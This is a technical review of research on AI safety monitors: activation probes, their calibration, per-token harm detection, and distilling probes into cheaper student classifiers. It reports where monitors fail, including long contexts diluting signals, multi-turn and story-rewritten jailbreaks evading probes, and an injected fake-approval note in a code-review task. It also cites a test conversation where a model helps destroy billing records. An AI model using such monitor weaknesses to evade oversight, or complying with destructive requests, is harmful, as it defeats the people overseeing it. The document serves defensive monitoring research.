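A student can preserve a probe's ranking of cases and still lose its calibration. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did but had about twice the calibration error. That confidence was nearly right below 50% but too high above it, and forecasts stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The model had learned to forecast by reinforcement learning on real outcomes, not from a probe's scores, so the result shows that training can bring stated confidence up to a probe's ranking performance without a probe. It also shows that good ranking does not guarantee good calibration.

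Conversely, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues found that probes did better than stated confidence on both ranking and calibration. The probes' AUROCs were 0.768 and 0.783, against 0.669 and 0.691 for stated confidence. After the researchers removed responses that gave away the answer or a probability during the reasoning, the difference in ranking for the Flash model was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in calibration was large in both models, with an ECE of 0.054 for the probe against 0.287 for stated confidence in one, and 0.102 against 0.255 in the other.

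A probe's scores are not always better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. Of the probes Sarfati and colleagues tried, those that weight tokens by attention ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. A student trained on their scores would presumably learn the overconfidence too. On mathematics problems, a model trained to state calibrated confidence had a lower ECE than its probe (0.125 against 0.143) once the researchers rescaled its stated confidence, although the probe still ranked answers better than any alternative.

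### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Untrained models may state their confidence so badly because they represent it separately from their chance of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two linear probes in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One used activations from prompts that asked only for an answer, and predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. The other used activations from prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, and predicted the rating. Both probes worked, but their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

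As a simplification, suppose the activation h moves along a direction a when the model is more likely to be right, and the model's stated confidence depends linearly on v·h for some direction v. Moving h along a then changes the stated confidence in proportion to v·a. If a and v are perpendicular, v·a is zero, and h can move a long way along a without changing what the model states.

Perpendicular weight vectors alone do not prove this, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated scores if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar tested part of this objection by finding ten predictive directions for each property instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, close to the 79.1 degrees for random sets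 of the same size.

The prompt also affects how closely the directions for high accuracy and high confidence align. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, their cosine was as high as +0.26. When it asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the activations associated with stating high confidence pointed away from those associated with being right. Training a student to answer and state its confidence together, as in the Gemma study, may therefore start from a harder position than training it to state its confidence alone.

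If the model already has the information but does not express it, an adapter only needs to connect the model's internal estimate to its stated confidence. Tests on the probe-trained students support this account. Cacioli used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. At the position where the model states its confidence, the patches worked in both directions, at rates of 91% and 89%, and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Their effect grew almost steadily with layer depth, while patches in the middle of the question did no better than chance. The adapter thus seems to act mainly on the route from the internal estimate to the confidence token, though the tests do not identify which components carry the signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides separate evidence that fine-tuning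 can strengthen this link. It reports that a LoRA adapter brought the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B closer to the uncertainty in its answers.

Miao and Ungar kept the probe instead of distilling it. For each question, their probe estimates the chance of a right answer, and the software then adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activations so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The method needs a separate run for the confidence question, and the reported confidence is an average over 50 samples. Averaging restores much of the resolution lost in a single written number, but an operator who already has the probe's estimate could use that directly.

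### A score at every token

Reducing a response to a single score also loses the position of the signal. Suppose a probe gives the four parts of one response scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives all four parts of another response 0.3. Both average 0.3, so a student trained on the average learns the same target for a response with one dangerous passage as for one that is mildly suspicious throughout. Training on the maximum would separate these two, but the student still couldn't locate the passage.

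The Iris Cyber Probe is designed to keep position. It runs on Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection AI. At each token, the trained version reads the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers and reduces them to 64 features. A small recurrent network then updates its running summary u, which has 128 entries:

u_t = (1 − g_t)·u_{t−1} + g_t·c_t

The network computes the gate g_t and the new content c_t from the current token's features. Where an entry of g_t is near 0, the probe keeps the old value, and where the entry is near 1, the probe replaces that value with the new content. The score is a linear function of u_t, so it reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. A similar probe without this memory caught 83.3% of harmful chunks in the test described below, 10 percentage points fewer than Iris, although it also flagged slightly fewer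 harmless ones.

Alfano and colleagues had no labels for single tokens. Their labels covered chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. To train token scores from a chunk label y, they averaged the usual cross-entropy loss over the chunk's tokens with weights that favour high scores:

L = Σ α_t ℓ(s_t, y), with α_t proportional to e^(s_t/0.1)

A token that scores 0.5 above another gets about 150 times the weight. In a harmful chunk, the loss mainly pushes up the tokens that already score highest, so a few high-scoring tokens are enough to keep the loss low. In a harmless chunk, it pushes down the token most likely to cause a false alarm. Every token gets a score, but the labels apply to whole chunks, so they can't be used to check which tokens within a chunk should score high.

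The researchers tested Iris on 6,282 long conversations in which a model used tools, and compared it with Kimi K3 reading the text chunk by chunk. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

| Share flagged | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations | 94.1% | 92.6% |
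| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris and Kimi K3 were almost equally good at detecting that a conversation contained something harmful, but Iris was much better at finding the harmful parts. Some of its lead comes from flagging more chunks of every kind, but it also had a higher AUROC when restricted to false positive rates below 10% (0.884 to 0.781). The comparison does not isolate the value of activations, because Iris had trained on a million labelled chunks and Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. A text classifier trained on the same labels, or on Iris's scores, might close much of the gap.

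In one test conversation, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine work after a departure. The user first asked for an inventory of the files and later told the model to overwrite the ledger with random bytes. Iris did not flag the inventory, but it flagged the overwrite request and then the model's reasoning and command as the model complied. Kimi K3 scored the overwrite request 55 and the model's assistance 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73 respectively.

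Iris locates harm imprecisely. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, its first alert fell within the first harmful chunk in 56%, later in 28% and earlier in 10%, and it raised no alert in the rest. It also flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless ones. When the researchers read the disputed chunks, many appeared harmful, so in some cases the labels may be wrong rather than the alerts.

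In the most useful experiment for distillation, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair was trained on chunk labels and the other on a single label for each conversation. In the first pair, the chunk-trained probe had a restricted AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.900 at picking out harmful requests and 0.863 at picking out harmful assistance, while the conversation-trained probe had 0.641 and 0.614. For whole conversations the order reversed, with 0.947 for the chunk-trained probe and 0.958 for the other. Both probes read the same activations, so the loss of information about position came entirely from the labels. A student trained on one score per conversation would very likely lose the same information, even if its teacher scored every token. An operator who needs only a verdict on the whole conversation loses nothing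 and may gain slightly.

Scoring every token also creates more chances for a false alarm. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long, Iris flagged 0.56%, while three language models that judged whole sessions flagged between 0% and 0.09%. All three language models also did better than Iris at low false positive rates on single requests, which have no long context to search.

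Scoring each token also makes it possible to interrupt a response, whereas a verdict on a finished exchange comes too late to stop it. In a replay of 1,282 recorded attacks that had got past Beam's defences, Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 more while the model was writing it. For these attacks, one verdict just before the answer would have caught nearly as many as continuous scoring. Detecting harm that first appears in the answer would depend more on the later scores.

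### Marking the words that matter

Some tasks require knowing where in a text something appears. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal data from messages before its AI agents processed them, and a verdict that a message contains personal data does not show which words to delete. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector that the two companies built, which labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. The researchers scored it on whole items, counting an exact match if it found the right start and end tokens and a partial match if it covered at least half of the item.

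The detector reads activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that processes the same messages alongside the main model. This means it isn't a live probe on the model that answers the user, but it illustrates the difference between a score per token and a stated verdict. The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model reached 51% when the researchers prompted it to find the personal data and write out the results.

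Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to label the tokens directly. It did as well as the best probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. So a trained text classifier can preserve position well, at least when the property is visible in the words, as a phone number is. DeBERTa learned from labels rather than a probe's scores, but training on scores would be much the same. A teacher score would replace each token's label, and the loss would be the usual cross-entropy summed over the tokens.

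DeBERTa reads a whole passage before labelling any of it, which suits a message that the user has already sent. But a student that monitors a response as the model writes it has to score each token from the preceding text alone, as a live probe does. An adapter that gives its verdict in words is poorly suited to this, because it would have to branch off from the conversation, process the monitoring question and answer it again at every position where the operator wanted a score. A classifier that outputs a number at each token avoids this repetition. Neither Goodfire nor Alfano and colleagues trained such a student on a probe's token scores, so it is unknown how much of Iris's localisation it would keep.

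## Loss of access when the student sees less than the probe

A live probe has native access, meaning it reads the activations of the run that produced the behaviour. A student often has less to work from, such as the same conversation in a different format, the question alone, or text that a much smaller model has to interpret. By the argument from determinism, a student with enough capacity can still match the probe if its input determines the score. How close realistic students come has to be measured, and it depends heavily on what information is missing.

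### Rereading the transcript

Oldfield and colleagues measured how much native access helps with a question whose answer isn't stated in the transcript. In their main task, a model reads a forum post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, and replies A for yes or B for no. The user adds a hint, such as their opinion that the author is in the wrong. The monitor must judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

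To get the true label, the researchers ran each post with and without the hint. Let q_c be the model's answer without the hint, q its answer with the hint, and q* the answer the hint suggests. The label is

y = 1 if q_c ≠ q* and q = q*, and 0 otherwise

The data exclude cases in which the model went against the hint. Suppose the hint suggests A and the model answers A. The label y is 1 if the hint changed the model's answer from B, and 0 if the model would have answered A anyway. In both cases the transcript shows the model agreeing with the hint, so a reader has to infer y from the post and from knowledge of the model.

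The monitors were small adapters that stayed off until the exchange was over. Once on, an adapter could draw on the model's stored states at every layer and position, which makes it a more flexible reader than a linear probe on one layer. One monitor worked from the original conversation. The others worked from altered versions, which the same model had processed afresh:

- In the paraphrased version, another language model had reworded the post.
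- The serialised version kept every word but packed the whole conversation into a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- The system-prompted version kept the words and the turns, but added a notice at the start that the conversation was a replay.

The researchers trained a separate adapter for each version, always on the labels of the original run. The table gives average AUROCs over five training runs. The last two rows are untrained baselines.

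| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Log-probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Original conversation, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

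Native access gave the highest average in all four models, but its lead over the strongest altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. A lead of 0.014 means the monitor ranks about 14 more pairs correctly per 1,000. For Gemma 4 12B, the 95% confidence interval for the lead included zero.

Rewording the post caused a much larger loss. The lead over the paraphrased version was 0.067 to 0.102, 5 to 15 times the lead over the strongest alternative. Training cannot restore the exact wording that a paraphrase discards, whereas the serialised and system-prompted versions keep every original word. An operator who stores summaries or cleaned-up transcripts for a student to read should therefore expect a larger loss than one who stores the exact text.

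The small loss in the serialised and system-prompted versions comes from the changed context, not from rerunning the model, since the monitor with native access also worked from a replay. A student that reuses the monitored model should therefore receive the conversation in its original format.

### One number from the original run

The log-probability baseline in the table uses very little of the original computation. It scores each case by

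log p(other answer) − log p(q*)

If the model only narrowly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have answered differently without the hint. The size of that preference alone gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. An outsider can calculate the size of the preference if the commercial interface returns log-probabilities.

It was much less reliable on a second task, in which the model fetched a proposed code change and decided whether to accept it. The fetched data contained an injected note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change. The monitor had to judge whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. In Qwen3-14B, the log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.94 for native access. In Gemma 4 12B, they did slightly better than native access (0.82 against 0.80), but the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and there was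 less than half as much data for this model. Native access beat the strongest altered version by 0.011 in Qwen and 0.009 in Gemma, much as in the first task.

### Cases that turn on the exact wording

Native access had only a small lead on average, but its lead was often much larger on posts whose label changed when they were reworded, meaning that the hint made the difference under one wording but not the other. These made up 13% to 17% of the test posts, depending on the model. The model was presumably close to giving either answer on these posts, so details of the particular run determined which one it gave. All monitors did worse on them, and the AUROC of the log-probability baseline was as much as 0.275 lower than on the other posts. Native access still had the highest average in all four models. Each test set contained only 126 to 172 such posts, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

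In Qwen3-14B, Oldfield and colleagues found that native access also helped when the monitor read the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the activations containing traces of the hint.

The study is indirect evidence about distillation. Its models chose between two single-token answers, with written reasoning switched off. Written reasoning might give a text reader more information, or it might mislead the reader if it left out the real cause. All the altered versions also still passed through the monitored model itself. A separate text classifier doesn't have that advantage and would probably lose more.

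### Predicting the score before the answer

A student has less to work with if it must judge an answer that the model has not yet written, but judging early takes less compute. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports that a probe that reads the model's state after the answer needs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much inference as one that reads it after the question. The paper's method, future confidence distillation, trains the earlier probe on the later probe's scores. This directly tests distillation from a probe, although the student here is itself a small linear model that reads activations.

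The model first receives a question and a request to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Its state at the last token of this prompt is h_pre. It then answers the question and receives a second request for an estimate, which gives the state h_post. A linear probe learns to predict from h_post whether the answer was right, and its probability becomes the teacher score t. The student D reads only h_pre and minimises the squared error

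Σ (D(h_pre) − t)²

The student is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Kale tested the method on five open models and nine question sets, and compared the student with a probe that also read h_pre but was trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong.

| AUROC | Probe before the answer | Student before the answer | Teacher after the answer | Reported share of gap recovered | Share calculated from the averages |
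|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 66.1% | 58% |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 58.5% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 31.7% | 53% |

The reported percentages don't follow from the averages beside them. For facts, the student recovered an average of 0.035 of a gap of 0.060, or 58%. Kale does not state how the percentages combine results from different models, but may have calculated one for each model and then averaged them. For example, if one student recovers 0.09 of a gap of 0.10, and another ends up 0.01 below the baseline when the gap is 0.02, their percentages are 90% and −50%, which average 20%. Together, though, the students recovered 0.08 of a total gap of 0.12, or 67%. Percentages of very small gaps are unstable, so the shares calculated from the averages are probably the better guide. By that measure, logic ranks ahead of facts, and mathematics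 is still last.

The student's AUROC retains 88% to 90% of the teacher's margin over chance (0.5) in all three subjects. But the teacher was itself weak, especially in mathematics.

Graded scores may account for part of the student's success. In a separate comparison on facts, the ridge student had an ECE of 0.121, against 0.156 for the best probe trained directly on right and wrong answers. When Kale used logistic regression for the student, the ECE rose to 0.183, worse than that of the directly trained probe. The software library's logistic regression accepts only class labels, so this student probably learned from scores reduced to hard labels. A ridge probe trained directly on right and wrong answers had an ECE of 0.220, so ridge regression was not an advantage in itself.

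Kale also found that the student beat a directly trained probe when both had only 25 training examples. That comparison favors the student because its teacher had learned from the full training set, so the student benefited indirectly from many more labels.

### Why the student falls short

Kale set the model to choose the most likely token at every step, so the question and the model's weights determined the answer and therefore the teacher's score. In principle the student falls short for lack of computation, because a student that could work out the model's answer could also work out the score. A linear regression on one vector cannot do that. The low recovery in mathematics fits this explanation, since those answers usually take the most steps.

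Deployed models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. A student that sees only the question can at best predict the teacher's average score over the possible answers, which makes part of the loss permanent. That average can still help an operator decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but not which of two sampled answers to the same question to trust.

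The student also transferred poorly between subjects. When Kale trained it on some question sets and tested it on another from the same subject, 500 training examples were enough for it to beat the directly trained probe in all five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the student's ECE was 0.280 and the probe's was 0.305. When the test questions came from a different subject, the student had a higher ECE than the probe at four of the seven training-set sizes. Neither was usable there, with ECEs between 0.55 and 0.63. A constant guess of 50% would have scored at most 0.15, because Kale had balanced the question sets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%.

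### A small model that reads only text

Kale's student still reads the monitored model's activations, whereas the student in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) reads only text. The paper's method, ProbeKD, uses a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters) to teach DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million). The experiment directly tests how well a text model can learn from a probe, but the probe's task is answering multiple-choice questions, not monitoring.

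The probe reads the last token's activations from all 28 layers, 100,352 numbers in total, and passes them through a small neural network that gives each option a probability. It learns from the correct answers. The student then reads the question as text and minimises

0.7 × (mismatch with the probe's probabilities) + 0.3 × (cross-entropy on the correct answer)

The student therefore learns from the correct answers as well as from the probe. Brown and Russell compared this student with one that learned from the large model's output probabilities and with one that learned from the correct answers alone.

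| Accuracy | Probe | Student of the probe | Student of the model's outputs | Student of correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 50.3% | 29.4% | 26.6% | 29.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 91.2% | 50.1% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 97.2% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 73.5% | 30.7% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

Students trained on the probe's signal beat students trained on the model's outputs by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A probe can be a better teacher than the model it reads because it picks up information that is missing from the model's outputs. On AQuA-RAT, only 44.7% of the model's answers were right.

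But the student fell well short of the probe. Guessing gets 20% on AQuA-RAT, which has five options per question, and 25% on the others. Measured above that level, the student kept 69% of the probe's margin on ARC-Easy, 38% on ARC-Challenge, 31% on AQuA-RAT and 12% on MMLU. Training on the probe's scores did not clearly beat training on correct answers alone, either. ProbeKD did worse on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, although Brown and Russell write that it consistently matches or exceeds training on correct answers. Its average over the four sets was also slightly lower (46.3% against 46.7%).

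The student saw the full question text, which determines the probe's score, but it lacked the larger model's knowledge and computation and had only about 1,100 to 2,300 training questions per set. A larger student did not reliably help. On AQuA-RAT, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters scored 21.3%, barely above guessing. More training questions might have helped, and the probe could have scored questions that have no answer key, but the students trained only on the labelled sets.

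The student kept more of the probe's calibration than of its accuracy. On AQuA-RAT, the probe averaged 52% confidence with 50.3% accuracy. Its student was still fairly well calibrated, averaging 35.5% confidence with 29.4% accuracy, while a student trained on the model's outputs averaged 48% confidence with 26.6% accuracy.

Solving algebra problems is a hard test for a small text model. Many monitoring tasks are much easier, and the DeBERTa model that Goodfire trained to find personal data roughly matched a probe. The loss probably grows with how much of the large model's own knowledge a judgement requires.

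### Studies that find no benefit from activations

Researchers disagree about whether activations add useful information beyond what is in the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained some code and got a function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

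The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. An AI agent then estimated the chance that each claim was true. With the transcript alone, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814. They also gave it tools that answer questions about Gemma's activations, describe them in words or list the features active in them. With any one of these tools, its AUROC was between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 did not improve either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that describes activations in words.

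That tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly identified the first as the cause of the second for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. Less explicit clues were more common, but they mostly repeated what the agent could already see in the transcript.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised a similar doubt about earlier successes with such tools. The benchmarks asked for facts such as the currency of a country that the input mentioned. The best tool for putting Llama 3.1 8B's activations into words answered 64% of these questions correctly, the same share as the model itself when it read the input text. For Ministral 8B, the best tool answered 61% correctly, compared with 68% for the model reading the text. Li and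 colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the tool's on most of the tasks, so the tool may have done little more than recover the input.

Neither result shows that a trained probe is redundant. Engineers train a probe for one question, while these tools must describe activations without such training. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be present but that current tools fail to extract it. The benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined could not have revealed an advantage, because the text alone contained what a reader needed to answer. The tools have done better at uncovering behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where the activations contain concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The backdoor that MacDiarmid and colleagues detected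 with a probe was of this type.

A second experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is closer to distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour, and also to judge the same claims about each other. A model judging itself did no better than the other model judging it. This suggests that a separate text model can replace an adapter on the monitored model, at least for this task. But with about 1,500 test claims, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one Oldfield and colleagues found.

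The result also conflicts with earlier work. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Belinda Li and colleagues used the same two models and found that each had an advantage in predicting itself. Li's task was narrower, covering only whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or that models need more training data before it appears on a varied task.

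### Agreement between models can hide a benefit

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer an explanation for some of the negative results. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read those of a different model given the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

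On factual questions, pairs of the tested models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe that perfectly predicted whether model B would be right, but had no information specific to model A, would therefore be about 80% accurate at predicting whether A would be right. That average would make it look like a good monitor of A, even though it would be wrong on every question where the models differ.

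Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes on only the questions where the two models differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave a small but statistically significant advantage for all three models and all three question sets. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a source of activations and as a model to predict, most of the advantages were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, and a few were no longer significant. The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact from memory. There was no advantage in mathematics, where a problem's difficulty seems to depend mostly on the problem itself, so another model's activations reveal it just as well.

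Selecting these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because what it has learned about the other model's success now leads it to wrong predictions. The test is good evidence that activations carry information specific to one model, but it overstates how much that information would improve a monitor on ordinary traffic. The full test sets are a better guide to that. The comparison was also mainly with other models' activations, not with a text classifier. The closest thing to a text classifier was a probe on a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector for tasks such as search. On the full factual sets, a probe on the model's own activations did only slightly better.

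Much of what the probes detected was fairly superficial. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes on the model's activations kept 54% to 75% of their margin over guessing. The probes may have been responding largely to how familiar the topic was to the model, which a text classifier could learn to estimate from many examples of the model's successes and failures.

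The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Ashuach and colleagues and Oldfield and colleagues both found that access to a model's own computation adds little on average, but more when the model's behaviour is hard to infer from the text. A random test sample contains few such cases, so a student could pass an ordinary evaluation and still fail on them. Before retiring a probe, an operator can check for these failures by scoring the student separately on inputs where a paraphrase changes the model's behaviour or where similar models behave differently.

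## Drift under new inputs and updated models

A student that matches its probe at launch can later diverge from it because the inputs or the monitored model change. Input shift is a change in the texts a monitor receives after training. For example, users may start pasting in whole codebases, or attackers may find a new way to disguise a harmful request. Model shift is a change in the monitored model's weights, and therefore in its activations, such as when a developer fine-tunes or replaces the model.

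When an update changes the activation for a text x from h(x) to h′(x), a live probe's score changes from w·h(x) + b to w·h′(x) + b, but a student text classifier distilled from the probe still gives x the same score. Under input shift, every monitor receives texts unlike those it was trained on. The two shifts can happen together, because a new model writes different responses, which are new inputs for any student that scores them.

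### One harmful token in a long text

Text length is a well-documented problem for production probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests from activations in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short texts, and tested the probes on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

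The simplest probe averages the token scores. Suppose one harmful token scores 20, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The averages for a text of 10 tokens and a text of 10,000 are

(20 − 9) / 10 = 1.1

(20 − 9,999) / 10,000 = −0.998

The probe flags the short text and misses the long one. Lowering the threshold would hardly help. A wholly harmless text averages −1, and the harmful token moves the long text's average from that by only 0.002, far less than the normal variation among harmless texts.

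An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving important tokens more weight. A small network turns each activation into a vector y_j, and the probe computes

score = Σ e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

where q determines how much weight a token gets and v determines what it contributes. These softmax weights always sum to 1, so every extra token takes a share. If q·y_j is 7 for the harmful token and 0 for the others, the harmful token has a weight of e^7, or about 1,097, against 1 for each of the others. Its share is 99% in a text of 10 tokens, 10% in a text of 10,000 and 0.1% in a text of 900,000.

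The MultiMax design replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

For each of several vectors v_k, the probe finds the highest token score, then adds up these scores. In the first example, the maximum is 20 regardless of the text's length.

But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If every harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a text of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but one MultiMax probe with 20 vectors did flag 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further tests. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then the maximum over all the windows, so a single stray token usually counts for less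 and text outside a window can't dilute a harmful passage within it.

### Which shifts the Gemini probes handled

The table compares four probe designs and two Gemini models given the text and a fixed prompt. Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using short texts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
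|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe (windows) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

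The new pooling rules largely fixed the long-context failure. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting causes too many alarms on long texts, but their error rates show too few, since the attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most long attacks. Training an attention probe on long texts also worked, cutting missed long attacks to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short texts because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

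Better probe designs only partly solved the problem of detecting multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become harmful over several messages, even though the training data included such attacks. A linear probe that takes the maximum of a running average missed 5.4% of them, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

None of the probes was trained on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The attention-based designs caught nearly all the publicly known ones, but the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt, although passing uncertain cases to a language model lowers the overall error.

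The two Gemini models give some idea of how a student that reads text might perform. Given the same texts and prompt, Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%. Neither had trained on a probe's scores, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an operator who wants a student that is cheap to run would probably choose a small model.

### Errors a student inherits and errors it adds

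Let y be the truth for a text, s the probe's score and f the student's. The student's error is

f − y = (f − s) + (s − y)

Distillation reduces only the difference between the student's output and the probe's, and it does so reliably only on texts like those the probe scored for training. A student that closely matches the probe also reproduces the probe's errors.

Suppose the probe gives the wrong verdict on 3% of some new type of text, and the student disagrees with it on 10%. If verdicts are yes or no, the student is wrong when it agrees with a wrong probe or disagrees with a right one. Its error rate is 7% if its disagreements include all the probe's mistakes, and 13% if they include none. Agreement with the probe limits how much worse than the probe the student can be, but an operator has to measure that agreement on the new texts to know the limit there.

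An engineer could have the probe score some long texts and add them to the student's training data. This would probably help if the teacher were the selected Gemini probe, but the averaging probe's scores would teach the student that long attacks are harmless. A small text classifier may also have to read a long prompt in pieces, and averaging the scores of those pieces would again dilute the signal from an attack.

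A live probe is easier to correct than a student that has learned to judge whole texts, because the probe has a separate pooling rule that an engineer can change without retraining. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the pooling rule in a probe of their selected design with MultiMax, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 3.0% to 1.7%, but the share of long harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.2% to 1.9%.

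A probe with native access can also perform worse when its inputs shift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless ones contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, but only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, a set built differently. The best classifier that saw only the text had a lower AUROC than the probes on both sets, but its drop was smaller, from 0.728 to 0.640.

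Thresholds transferred even worse. Those that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A student trained to reproduce these scores would tend to have the same problem, and the operator would have to reset the student's threshold for the new traffic.

### A probe and its student on the same new data

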